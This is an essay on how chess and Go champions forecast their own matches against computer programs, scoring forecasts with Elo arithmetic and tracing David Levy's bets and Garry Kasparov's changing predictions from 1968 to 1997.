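# What champions predicted before their own matches against machines

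## What counts as a champion's forecast and how it can be scored

In February 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, predicted that he would beat Google's program AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, according to Butler Eagle's *Champion to face computer*. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March, as Janjevic reported in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016).

Other leading players have made public forecasts before facing a computer. The chess master David Levy began betting on himself in 1968, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov gave his opinion of machines for years before losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and four poker professionals had expectations going into a long match with the program Libratus in 2017. Together these cases suggest that masters underestimate machines that are close to overtaking them. Testing that claim, and explaining it if it is true, starts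 with establishing exactly what each player forecast and how much a single result can prove.

### Match forecasts, date forecasts and "never" forecasts

A match forecast predicts the result of one match, such as "5–0". A date forecast predicts when machines will reach some standard, such as "not before 2000". A "never" forecast predicts that they never will. Players often make all three in the same interview, and later writers tend to treat them as the same.

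Suppose a strong grandmaster named Marta is a month away from a six-game match with a chess program. She predicts that she will win 4–2, that no program will beat the world champion in a match for at least ten years, and that no machine will ever play as well as the best people. She wins 4–2. Three years later an improved program beats the world champion, and within a few more years programs are plainly stronger than anyone. Marta was exactly right about her own match, seven years off on the date, and wrong that machines would never play as well as the best people. With slightly different luck, she could have blundered twice and lost her match while the world champion held out for another twelve years, in which case her match forecast would have failed and her date forecast would have come true.

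Events can refute a "never" forecast but can't confirm it. A forecast that gives a date can be scored only if someone specifies what standard the machine has to reach. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that Deep Blue's win in 1997 does not imply that it was stronger than Kasparov overall. It dates superhuman chess to 2006, when Rybka reached a rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, above Kasparov's record of 2851. A forecast of "not before 2000" is therefore wrong if the standard is winning one match against the champion, but right if the standard is a higher rating.

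### The crossover

The crossover in a game is the period in which the best machine goes from losing to winning matches against the best human. In chess it lasted about a decade. The table of man–machine events in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* (Regan) shows that Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the return match by a point in 1997. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor, drew with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, Kasparov drew with Deep Junior in 2003, and Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in 2006. The crossover in Go was much faster. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

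A champion needs no insight to predict a win well before the crossover or a loss well after it. Forecasting is harder in between, because the two sides are close enough in strength that luck decides many matches, and because the machine is changing quickly. Grace notes that a version of AlphaGo from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. A player who prepared for the October version by studying the May games would have been studying a much weaker program.

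Developers may also keep the new version to themselves. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, write that outsiders knew two things about the machine Kasparov was to meet in 1997: its makers had rebuilt the chess chip, and a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had been working full-time on its chess knowledge. A champion who makes a forecast in that situation is partly guessing what the developers have changed.

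### From a rating lead to a match result

Ratings offer a way to say how strong a forecast was. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the share of points each should score. If a player leads by D points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where the expected score is the average number of points per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. With no lead the formula gives 0.50. A lead of 100 gives 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 1/(1 + 0.316), or 0.76. It also runs backwards: AlphaGo's 89 wins in 100 games correspond to a lead of about 363 points over its own version of five months before, although a gain against an older copy of itself need not carry over in full to human opponents.

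The formula predicts results between people fairly well. Before the 1972 world championship match, Bobby Fischer's rating was 125 points above Boris Spassky's. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) converts that gap into an expected score of 13.4 points for Fischer from the 20 games played. Fischer scored 12.5.

To get from one game to a match, take five games with no draws, as in Go, and treat the games as independent. A player with a 200-point lead wins each game with probability 0.76. The chance of 5–0 is 0.76 multiplied by itself five times, about 25%. A 4–1 score can come about in five ways, because the loss can fall in any of the five games, and its chance is 5 × 0.76⁴ × 0.24, about 40%. For 3–2 there are ways to place two losses among five games, ten in all, and the chance is again about 25%. That leaves a little over 9% for losing the match. The same sum for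 other leads gives:

| Player's rating lead | Wins 5–0 | Wins 4–1 | Wins 3–2 | Loses the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 40% | 25% | 9% |
| 100 | 11% | 30% | 34% | 25% |
| 0 | 3% | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| −100 | 1% | 5% | 19% | 75% |

A predicted score implies how much stronger the player thinks they are than the opponent. A score of 5–0 or 4–1 is more likely than not only if the player leads by about 136 rating points or more, whereas any lead makes winning the match more likely than not. A player who predicts "5–0 or 4–1" and then wins 3–2 was right about the winner but may have misjudged the opponent's strength.

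Chess games can end in draws, and the formula does not determine how often. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) analyzes 7.7 million rated games and finds that a player rated 2500 with the white pieces against one rated 2300 wins about 69% of the time, draws 17% and loses 13%.

The assumption that the games are independent is less reliable. People tire, lose heart, or find a weakness in the program's play in the second game and exploit it again in the fourth. Above all, nobody knows the rating difference D. Suppose a champion thinks there is an 80% chance that the program is 200 points weaker and a 20% chance that it is 200 points stronger. The champion's chance of winning a five-game match is then 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.09, or about 74%. A champion certain of the 200-point lead would have said 91%. Most of the risk comes from uncertainty about the program's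 strength rather than luck in the games.

### What one result can show

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½–2½ in 1997, a score that would be common between exactly equal players. If such players drew half their games and each won a quarter, the half-points in a six-game match would be split like twelve tosses of a fair coin. One side or the other would win 3½–2½ in 39% of matches, making it the most common result, ahead of 4–2 and a 3–3 tie. ChessBase's *Are the chess World Champions just lucky?* puts the actual draw rate in world championship games since 1966 higher than the half assumed here, at about 66%.

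The coins can also be biased by the Elo formula to compare two cases in which the players are unequal. A machine that is 100 points stronger wins by exactly 3½–2½ about 21% of the time, and one that is 100 points weaker does so about 7% of the time. After seeing that score, an observer who began undecided between the two cases should put the odds that the machine was stronger at about three to one, which is some evidence but far from proof. A 4–1 result in Go would move the same observer to nearly six to one.

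Results between people support this. Elo compared the results of 114 chess matches with the players' ratings. Each match had eleven or more games, so even the shortest were nearly twice as long as Deep Blue's. The lower-rated player won 13 and drew 20, so the favourite failed to win 33 of the 114. ChessBase calculates that a winning margin is statistically significant only if the score is at least 12½–7½ in a match scheduled for 24 games, or 7–3 in one scheduled for twelve.

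To compensate for the shortage of games, Regan rates the moves instead of the results, using a later chess program to evaluate them. For the 1997 match, his method rates Deep Blue at 2850, plus or minus 190, and Kasparov at 2585, plus or minus 260, so the ranges overlap. A bigger problem is that it also rates Deep Blue about 300 points above Kasparov in the 1996 match, which Kasparov won 4–2. Regan warns that the ratings measure how closely a player's moves match the program's, and that they reflect accuracy better than the difficulty a player creates for the opponent.

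A single match is weak evidence of who was stronger, and even weaker evidence of whether the loser was a bad forecaster. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence agrees with how often the forecasts come true. A player who says "90%" before each of ten matches and wins nine is well calibrated, but would seem overconfident to anyone who saw only the loss. Even a champion who leads by 200 rating points will lose about one in eleven five-game matches.

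A single correct forecast proves as little, because it may be luck. Elo remarked of the Fischer–Spassky match that so many people were guessing at so few possible scores that somebody was bound to name the right one. Judging calibration requires a series of forecasts with stated confidence levels, and champions have seldom supplied either. With a single forecast, we can still check how probable the result was, given the strength that the forecast implied. For a player with the 136-point lead that makes "5–0 or 4–1" an even bet, the chance of losing by 4–1 or worse is under 4%. Such a loss is strong evidence against the implied lead, but it doesn't show whether the player could have known better.

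### Wagers, statements and other evidence

Wagers have the clearest terms. Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, which fixes the opponent, the standard and the date. We can infer less from it about his confidence. Risking an amount a to win an amount b makes sense whenever the chance of winning is above a/(a + b), so an even-money bet shows only that the bettor put that chance above one half, whether at 55% or 99%. The bet is even weaker evidence of confidence if the stake is small beside the bettor's income, or if the bet brings attention worth more than the stake.

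Most of the record consists of press statements. They are dated and usually in the player's own words, so they are good evidence of what the player was willing to say. They are weaker evidence of what the player believed, because a pre-match statement may also be publicity. Schaeffer and Plaat report IBM's own figure of more than $250 million in free favourable advertising from the 1996 match, and a prize fund of $1.1 million for the rematch. With that much money involved, everyone had a reason to make the contest sound worth watching, and champions are also expected to sound confident.

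Players can also have a reason to talk up the machine, since doing so gives them an excuse if they lose. It is therefore useful to compare a player's forecast with how long the player prepared and what terms the player accepted, and to check whether the forecast changed as the match approached. Lee's forecast did change. The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) reports that he conceded, the day before the first game, that his predicted score might not hold.

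Surveys show how common an opinion was, which helps in judging whether a champion was unusually mistaken or shared the general view. In a poll on a Go players' forum, in the thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 71% of 113 voters picked Lee, and 26% picked him to win 5–0. The voters were self-selected, so they may not represent Go players in general. The percentages also don't measure probability, since 26% of voters can choose 5–0 without any of them giving it a 26% chance.

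Betting odds give a probability once the bookmaker's margin is removed, and they pool the views of people with money at risk. But in a small market on a novelty event, the odds may reflect little more than newspaper stories, and the bettors had no more access to the laboratory than the players did.

Ratings are unaffected by showmanship or by a player's opinion of himself. Elo saw some truth in the paradox that "every chessplayer believes himself better than his equal". But a ratings forecast for a man–machine match is only as reliable as the machine's rating. The human's rating rests on hundreds of games, while Regan counts at most a dozen games against people under tournament conditions for any major version of a program. The US chess federation calls a rating provisional until it covers more than 25 games. Games between computers do not fill the gap, because they do not connect to the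 human rating scale.

Unlike the historical record, an experiment can collect private forecasts from many players who have the same information, then compare those forecasts with the results. This can separate a general habit of overrating oneself from a specific misjudgement of machines. Experiments are less directly relevant to champions' matches against machines, however, because the subjects are rarely world champions and their opponents are rarely machines that have become much stronger since anyone last saw them play.

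A player's later recollection is often the only source for the reasons behind a forecast. It is poor evidence of what the player expected, because by then the player knows the score, has a reputation to protect, and may sincerely remember more doubt than there was. A later explanation is most useful when it includes something that can be checked, such as which of the machine's games the player had seen before making the forecast.

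## Forecasts backed by money: David Levy's chess bets, 1968–1989

Two accounts of David Levy's first bet, recorded more than twenty years apart, agree on its terms. The earlier account is *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). In August 1968 Levy, then the Scottish champion, attended an artificial intelligence conference in Edinburgh. At a party one evening he won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading figure in the field. McCarthy said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

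The later account is a 2005 interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Levy would win the bet if no program had defeated him by the end of August 1978. He was earning £895 a year when he made it, so he was risking more than half a year's pay. They shook hands on the bet and put nothing in writing.

Levy remembered being absolutely certain he would win the bet. A few weeks earlier he had easily beaten a program by Alan Kotok at a computing congress in Edinburgh. He also thought that McCarthy, a fair amateur player, had no idea how complex chess was. The game against Kotok's program was weaker evidence than Levy believed. The program dated from the early 1960s, and a group at MIT already had a better one, Mac Hack. The bet also depended on how fast programs would improve, which a game against an old program couldn't show.

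At a later workshop, Seymour Papert of MIT said he would bet on five years instead of ten. Levy declined, saying that this would be unfair to Papert, and they settled on £250 for the original period. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written the chess program COKO, also bet Levy £250. Around 1974 Michie asked to double his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. Michie also stipulated that he would win his share only if he had helped to develop the program that beat Levy.

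These additions are better evidence of Levy's confidence than the original £500, because he knew the money was real when he invited Papert and Kozdrowicki in and when he accepted Michie's increase. He said he had plucked the £500 figure out of the air without expecting McCarthy to accept. Had he chosen it carefully, it could have been used to estimate his confidence. The Kelly criterion, a common rule for sizing bets, recommends staking 2p − 1 of the bettor's wealth on an even-money bet, where p is the chance of winning. If a year's salary was all that Levy had, £500 was 56% of it, the stake the rule would recommend to someone 78% sure of winning.

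### Forecasts along the way, 1973–1977

In 1973, halfway through the bet, Levy said that he would still win if it were extended by ten years. Alongside a 1979 interview, Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes a passage in which he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century. He also said that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book".

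A year later, Levy was commentating at the first world computer championship, in Stockholm, when an American program had the chance to give up a piece for a better position. Programs of the time normally sacrificed only when they could calculate a definite return. Levy told the audience he would be very surprised if the program made the sacrifice, and it did. In the 1979 interview he called this the first really significant jump he had seen in computer chess. It didn't put him off betting, though he dated Michie's increase too loosely to show whether it came before or after this game.

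That same year he made a narrower bet, on the endgame of rook and pawn against rook. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, he bet the programmers of CHAOS $100 that within a year they could not make a computer play it correctly for both sides. They paid the following year, having found the task too hard even to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, of the Soviet program Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka. About a year later he heard that he owed Arlazarov the Scotch.

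Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who was at the 1974 tournament, remembered Levy saying that computers would never play this ending. Thompson went to his room and worked out that a computer could calculate the result of every possible position in advance, store the results in a table, and look up its moves during a game. When he explained this the next day, Levy objected that the ending took too many moves to calculate. Thompson replied that the length didn't matter with a table, but he failed to persuade Levy, and he spent about ten years building such tables. Levy was right about what programs could do by searching ahead, but he hadn't allowed for a method that didn't require searching.

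Levy's main bet went untested for most of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as writing that before 1977 no program was good enough to justify a formal match. He did play several programs at once in a 1975 exhibition. Creative Computing (1977) describes him as moving quickly from board to board and worrying only about Chess 4.4, Northwestern University's program.

Levy played its successor, Chess 4.5, in Pittsburgh on 1 April 1977. He won the first of two planned games, which settled the match. Ginger_GM, in *The History of Computer Chess*, counts three such challenges before the final one, each of which ended after Levy won the first game. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Checkmate!' cried the robot* lists defeated opponents from Northwestern, MIT and the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, the home of Kaissa, but Levy told an interviewer in 2005 that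 he did not think he had ever played a match against Kaissa.

### Playing beyond the program's horizon

Levy won these games with a style he had worked out for playing computers. A chess program of the 1970s tried its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to a limited depth. It then scored the resulting positions, mainly by counting pieces, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one ply further multiplies the number of lines by about 35. Alpha–beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, reduces this to about six at best. Even then, a computer has to be about 36 times faster to look two plies further in the same time.

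Anything beyond the program's search depth has no effect on its choice of move. In the 1979 interview, Levy gave the example of a program that searches four moves ahead and is about to lose a knight. If giving up a pawn delays the loss of the knight to the fifth move, the program evaluates the sacrifice as losing a pawn instead of a knight. Once the pawn is gone, the program still can't save the knight, and it may give up something else to delay the loss again. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

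Levy's method exploited the same limit. He left the program's opening book, its stored list of good early moves, as soon as he could. He then steered for closed positions, in which blocked pawns leave few captures to calculate. On every turn he checked that the program had no trick within the next three, five or seven moves. If it had none, he could make moves whose purpose lay far in the future. The program could not connect these moves with a threat, so it would shift a defender or weaken a square that Levy intended to attack much later.

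He also used what he knew about particular programs. Before the Pittsburgh game he had noticed that the Northwestern program tended to exchange knights in the Sicilian Defence, because this left Black with an isolated pawn, which the program rated as a weakness. In that opening the isolated pawn hardly matters, and Black gains a majority of pawns in the centre. Levy played a slightly inferior move to take the program out of its opening book, expecting the exchange, and the program made it. His style could also baffle people. In *Explanation, please*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Porter (1977) asked Levy, then the magazine's chess columnist, to explain a "mysterious knight manoeuvre" he had played against a computer.

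Levy later summed up the method as "do nothing, but do it very well". Keene (1989), in *Computer slayer*, quotes Michie's explanation of why it worked well against programs but would not have worked against human masters, who can recognize a bad plan without calculating it to the end. Michie added that a stronger player who knew less about computers might be tempted into tactics and get lost in the complications. If so, ratings would have understated Levy's chances against a program and overstated those of some stronger players.

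Levy's method depended on the program's search staying shallow. With each extra ply of search, he had more tricks to check for and fewer plans that the program would miss.

### Toronto, 1978

The deciding match, scheduled for six games, began on 26 August 1978, days before the bet expired. At the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, Levy played Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a powerful computer in Minneapolis. He had already beaten Slate and the program when they played as a team in Detroit, though in a 2005 interview neither he nor his interviewer was sure when that game took place. In Toronto he wore a tuxedo and played in a soundproof glass booth. A tie would have won him the bet, since the program had to defeat him.

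Levy nearly lost the first game because, by his own account, he overdid the waiting strategy. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records that the program sacrificed a knight on move twelve to open the position around his king. Levy drew after 64 moves.

The next two games went as he had planned. He won the second as Black in a Sicilian, his lifelong favourite. He remembered playing a Sicilian with colours reversed in the third, which gave him an extra move as White, and the moves fit that memory. He aimed for a type of endgame he knew to be favourable. The queens came off by move 20, and the program lost 22 moves later.

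Levy now led 2½–½ and decided to see what would happen if he played sharply. He chose the Latvian Gambit, an opening he himself called really unsound, and lost in 55 moves. The game was slower than he remembered it in 2005, when he described a very sharp position in which the program "just killed me". The players traded queens on move eight, and Ginger_GM blames the loss on a series of small middlegame mistakes against a program searching nine or ten plies ahead.

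The experiment was not very risky, because Levy could lose the bet only by losing all three remaining games. If he was about 200 rating points stronger, as he believed, and no game ended in a draw, his chance of losing all three was about 1.4%. Losing the fourth game raised his chance of losing the bet to about 6%. He then went back to his long-term strategy, won the fifth game in 43 moves and took the match 3½–1½ without needing a sixth game.

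A score of 3½ from five games corresponds to a lead of about 147 rating points. Levy put the gap at 200 or more, arguing that he had thrown away the fourth game. He may have been right, but leaving out a loss usually raises a player's estimate of his own strength.

McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter. As Levy remembered it, McCarthy said that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him. The progress had come instead from "brute force" programs, which examine enormous numbers of positions with little understanding of any of them. McCarthy's forecast was still wrong, because the bet put no condition on how the program should work, and brute-force programs had also failed to win it. He remained disappointed with the direction of the field. McCarthy (1997) complained that computer chess might be easier to justify to a big company as publicity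 than as research.

Michie and Papert paid as well. Kozdrowicki did not, and Levy said so in a letter to the newsletter of the International Computer Chess Association in February 1979. Levy therefore collected £1,000 of the £1,250.

### A change of mind and a shorter bet

Six years before the 1979 interview, Levy had regarded the idea of an electronic world champion as science fiction. In the interview, he was asked about the statistician I. J. Good's suggestion that a computer could one day hold the title. He replied that he would have called it nonsense ten years earlier, but was now "absolutely sure" that it would happen in due course.

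His reason was speed. He thought it almost inevitable that within a decade computers would be 100,000 or even a million times faster, and that the best players would be "wiped out by sheer force of computer power". By the earlier calculation, that gain would add six to eight plies. Chess programs gained far less speed than he expected in those ten years, though he was still right that a computer would become champion. Levy said that the top programs of 1979 looked at up to two million positions per move. Ten years later Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, examined about 700,000 positions a second, or 126 million in three minutes. That is about 63 times as many, enough for a little over two extra plies, although Deep Thought also followed some forcing lines much further.

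Since 1973, Levy had seen the sacrifice in Stockholm, the annual tournaments where programmers exchanged ideas, and a program that could beat him if he played carelessly. In February 1979 he played Chess 4.8 on German television. He opened with the King's Gambit, another sharp choice, and drew after 89 moves.

His next bet covered a shorter period. Dan McCracken, who wrote well-known programming textbooks, suggested that Levy would not make such a bet again. Levy answered that he thought he was "good for another five years", and they bet $1,000. That same year he was certain that a machine would become world champion, but he gave no date, so he could consistently bet that none would beat him before 1984. The two views show that he had stopped assuming his present superiority would last.

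Levy played Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion, in 1984 to settle the bet. He had retired from competition against people in 1978, so he trained with Danny Kopec, another International Master. They played fast games to sharpen his tactics and refined the do-nothing strategy. Levy remembered winning 4–0, possibly with one game forfeited because of a hardware fault.

After that he declined to bet again. He did not expect to lose for a while, but he had seen the progress of Belle, Thompson's special-purpose chess machine. Instead of betting, he offered $1,000 to the first team to beat him in a match, and persuaded the magazine *Omni* to add $4,000. The prize would stand for as long as he lived. He could only lose money on this offer, so unlike his bets, it was not a forecast that he would win.

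Levy also underestimated how soon cheap machines would catch up. *Chessboard Champ*, a magazine profile from about 1984, reports his view that a microcomputer would be able to beat Belle and Cray Blitz within five to eight years. Keene (1988) noted in *Henceforward* that by November 1988 a commercial microcomputer had shared first place with Deep Thought in the North American computer championship. That was around the early end of Levy's range, and Deep Thought was stronger than either machine he had named.

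### The loss to Deep Thought

The outlook changed later that month, when Deep Thought tied for first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles in a tournament at Long Beach, California, and beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. In December, Raymond Keene, also a grandmaster, wrote that he was not sure Levy could still beat the top computer.

There was some evidence that he could. In *The Pentagon Plays Chess*, Dominic Lawson (1989) describes playing Deep Thought by telephone with half an hour for each side. Lawson, a journalist and former county player, had not played a tournament game in ten years. Levy told him beforehand that he would lose and advised him to do nothing, but do it very well. The machine made strategic mistakes from the third move on. Keene (1989), in *Deep thoughts*, shows that Lawson missed a winning line on move 32, when he was short of time. Lawson eventually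 lost on the clock.

Hans Berliner, who led computer chess research at Carnegie Mellon, had said his team would have a machine stronger than the world champion in about three years. After Lawson's game, Levy said he would happily bet Berliner £100,000 against it, but that Berliner would be "too chicken" to accept. Levy would have won, because no machine beat the champion in a match until 1997. But he made the offer expecting Berliner to refuse, and £100,000 was much more than he had ever actually risked.

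The match took place at the British Computer Society in London on 12 and 13 December 1989. Levy prepared with Kopec again, but he had been out of serious competition for more than ten years, and Deep Thought's team had added 30 new terms to the machine's formula for scoring positions. Levy lost all four games, in 36, 42, 22 and 34 moves, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*. Peter Jansen, who operated the machine in London, reported that by the time it played its 38th move in the second game, Deep Thought had found a forced mate in twelve. In 1978, Levy had checked for tricks of only three to seven moves. Deep Thought's team collected the *Omni* prize.

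In 2005 Levy said he had predicted the 4–0 score in advance. The nearest record from the time is another of Jansen's reports, posted to an internet chess group later in December 1989. Jansen wrote that Levy made no excuses, called Deep Thought "a very strong opponent" and said he had fully expected to lose. This supports the claim that Levy was pessimistic, but Jansen mentioned no predicted score, and Levy was speaking after he had lost. No record of the 4–0 forecast from before the first game is known.

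The missing score matters because "I will lose" and "I will lose every game" are very different forecasts. If no games are drawn, 0–4 is an even bet only for a player who thinks he has an 84% chance of losing each game, which corresponds to a rating deficit of about 290 points. Levy's memory is uncertain on other points too. He had forgotten the match with Kaissa, and in the same interview he first dated the Deep Thought match to 1991 before correcting himself. He probably expected to lose, but the exact score rests on his word alone. Jansen reported that bookmakers' odds before the match, by contrast, strongly favoured Levy.

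### What the bets add to the quotations

Levy made enough forecasts to allow a rough comparison between those that he backed with money or goods and those that he did not.

| Year | Forecast | Stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | No program beats him in a match by August 1978 | £500, later £1,250 | Right |
| 1973 | He would still win with ten more years | None | Right, but nobody tested it after 1984 |
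| 1973 | No program becomes an International Master before 2000 | None | Wrong by over a decade, if the title means playing strength |
| 1973 | An electronic world champion is science fiction | None | Wrong |
| 1974 | CHAOS's programmers cannot master the rook ending in a year | $100 | Right |
| 1977 | A similar bet on the rook ending with Arlazarov | A case of Scotch | Wrong |
| 1979 | No program beats him for five years | $1,000 | Right |
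| 1979 | A computer will be world champion in due course | None | Right |
| 1989 | No machine beats the world champion within three years | £100,000 offered, no taker | Right |
| 1989 | He will lose 0–4 to Deep Thought | None | Right, if he said it |

Levy bet on narrow claims with a deadline, but staked no money on his boldest claims of 1973. An interviewer may ask for opinions on the future of chess in general, while someone betting £250 wants to know which program, which match and by when. Payment also helps to preserve the exact terms. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* says McCarthy and Michie predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years, a much bolder forecast than the one they had bet on.

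Levy's bets are more informative as a sequence than individually. He accepted more risk in 1974, offered a bet of only five years in 1979 and stopped betting in 1984, five years before he lost. If he had not seen that machines would soon overtake him, he would have kept betting. In 1968, it was the computer scientists who misjudged the machines, by expecting too much of them.

But the cash bets whose terms are known were at even money, which leaves open how sure Levy was. The bets also brought him publicity, which he said in 2005 had been very good for his career, which came to include organizing computer tournaments and selling chess programs. With that much to gain, betting could have made sense even if he thought his chances were worse than even. He could also improve his chances by training and studying his opponents, so his confidence was partly a forecast of his own effort.

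Levy's record is weak evidence of when programs would beat the very best players, because he was never one of them. He gave his 1978 international rating as about 2,360 to 2,370, nearly 500 points below Kasparov's later peak. He later forecast Kasparov's matches too, but he could not turn those down when the programs became too strong, as he could with his own.

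## Statements over a decade: Garry Kasparov and other chess champions

Kasparov gave his forecasts at press conferences and in magazine interviews, where he had less to lose by being wrong than Levy did. He was also world champion throughout the years when machines caught up, so whenever he compared the best machine with the best human, he was talking about himself.

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, Garry Kasparov was asked whether a computer would be able to defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and he offered his advice to any grandmaster who had difficulties with computers. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, reported the exchange in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990). Kasparov's forecast failed within a year, when Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at Long Beach ten months later.

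Kasparov's claim was bolder than it sounds, because a single loss by any grandmaster would refute it. Even a program rated 200 points below its opponent should score about a quarter of the points. Programs were also improving steadily. According to Hsu and colleagues, the Northwestern program passed a rating of 2000 in 1979, and Belle passed 2200 in 1983. At that rate, 50 points a year, a machine would reach 2500, roughly the level of the weaker grandmasters, in 1989.

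Kasparov's own experience suggested otherwise. In 1985 he had played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. The German grandmaster Karsten Müller, who operated one of the machines, recalls the exhibition in *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018). The result showed how far the machines were below Kasparov, but it was a poor guide to how an ordinary grandmaster would do against a machine on a bad day several years later.

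Even people who followed the ratings often expected progress to stop. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Thought's builders, recalled in a 2005 interview that sceptics first expected programs to level off at a rating of around 2200. When a program passed that, they raised the limit to 2400, and then to 2500.

### "Never", and then two or three years

In 1989 Kasparov gave an interview to the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*, which the chess historian Edward Winter translated and quotes in *Chess and Computers*. The interviewer pointed out that Larsen and another top grandmaster, Lajos Portisch, had lost to computers, and asked whether a computer would one day be world champion. "Ridiculous!" said Kasparov. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He asked whether the interviewer could picture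 a machine writing a novel, or conducting the interview in his place.

Kasparov's forecast of "never" assumed that a machine would need intuition and imagination to beat him. But a program without either could still win if it calculated well enough to make up for them, a possibility Winter raised in the same year. Winter thought success would depend on whether programmers could teach machines to judge long-term plans, or make them so good at calculation that poor planning hardly mattered.

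Not all earlier champions were so dismissive. In 1968 Bobby Fischer, who won the title four years later, told readers of the magazine *Boys' Life* that a computer could eventually become champion, since that couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the moon, but he hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime. In 1963 Moscow television asked three grandmasters whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh expected a machine to be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, but this happened ten years sooner. David Bronstein, a former challenger for the title, expected separate championships for people and machines by 2000, and the first world computer championship took place in 1974. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, thought a machine could no more outplay a man than a mechanical composer could rival human imagination, but in 2004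 he acknowledged that "the computer can outdo anyone now".

Kasparov played Deep Thought in a match of two fast games in New York in October 1989. He won the first in 52 moves as Black. In the second, he captured the machine's queen on move 18, and its operators resigned 19 moves later. The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ `Mates Computer* reports that he found the machine's mind "too straight and too primitive" and predicted that machines would be able to beat strong grandmasters in two or three years.

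That is a very different answer from the one he had given in Paris 21 months before. He could still believe "never shall I be beaten" while expecting other grandmasters to lose, but the two forecasts are hard to reconcile for long. If machines were gaining 50 points a year and needed two or three years to catch a grandmaster rated 2600, they would need another four to catch a champion rated 2800. Someone who believed the October forecast should therefore have expected machines to catch the champion in about 1995 or 1996.

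Kasparov's October forecast was right if "able to beat" means winning some games, and if anything it was too cautious. By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters. But machines were not yet beating grandmasters regularly. In the Harvard Cup, a yearly contest between American grandmasters and programs with 25 minutes a side, the programs took 16% of the points in 1989 and 28% in 1992, and never more than 39%, according to Müller and Schaeffer. One program, Socrates, did win three of its five games in 1992, and it ran on a microcomputer.

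### Karpov in 1990, Larsen in 1993

Anatoly Karpov, a former champion about to challenge Kasparov for the title again, played Deep Thought at Harvard in February 1990. "Any human can make a mistake," he told reporters before the game, "but I believe I must win." Templeton, in *Karpov Beats Computer Champ*, took this as a statement of confidence. Karpov was speaking English, which he knew less well than Kasparov did, and he may have meant only that he ought to win. Few of these forecasts give a number, but Campbell put the machine's chances at one in ten at best.

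Karpov won in 65 moves, but the game was much closer than expected. According to Müller's analysis, the endgame Karpov chose on move 22 was theoretically drawn. Deep Thought's team thought the machine had held the draw for about 50 moves before blundering. Karpov was tired from his journey and had only minutes left on his clock near the end. He correctly predicted the result, but one game that he nearly failed to win is weak evidence that his confidence was justified.

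Karpov had not faced the strongest hardware either. The six-processor version that lost to Kasparov had serious software bugs, and the team went back to an older two-processor version when more turned up shortly before Karpov's game at Harvard. Hsu and colleagues believed that a stable six-processor machine would have been fast enough to avoid the losing blunder. Builders have a motive to explain away a loss, but both champions had beaten machines that their makers could improve just by getting existing equipment to work.

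Larsen played IBM's machine again in Copenhagen in February 1993. This version combined older hardware with parts of the new Deep Blue software. He won the first game and drew the other three, taking the match 2½–1½. Campbell explained that the team had feared the machine would use too much time, so they had limited its search in complicated positions. This harmed its play in the first game. After the team adjusted the program, Larsen didn't win another game.

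That year Larsen also called it nonsense to think that the team could build a machine able to beat Kasparov in 1994, and added, "Maybe in twenty more years." He was right about 1994, but twenty more years meant 2013, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Larsen's own loss to a machine had refuted Kasparov's 1988 forecast, so he can't have overlooked the danger for lack of experience. He also had reason to doubt the builders. In 1990 they had expected their next machine to play its first game in 1992, examining about a billion positions a second, and they thought this might make it stronger than Kasparov. When it played him in 1997, it was examining about 200 million.

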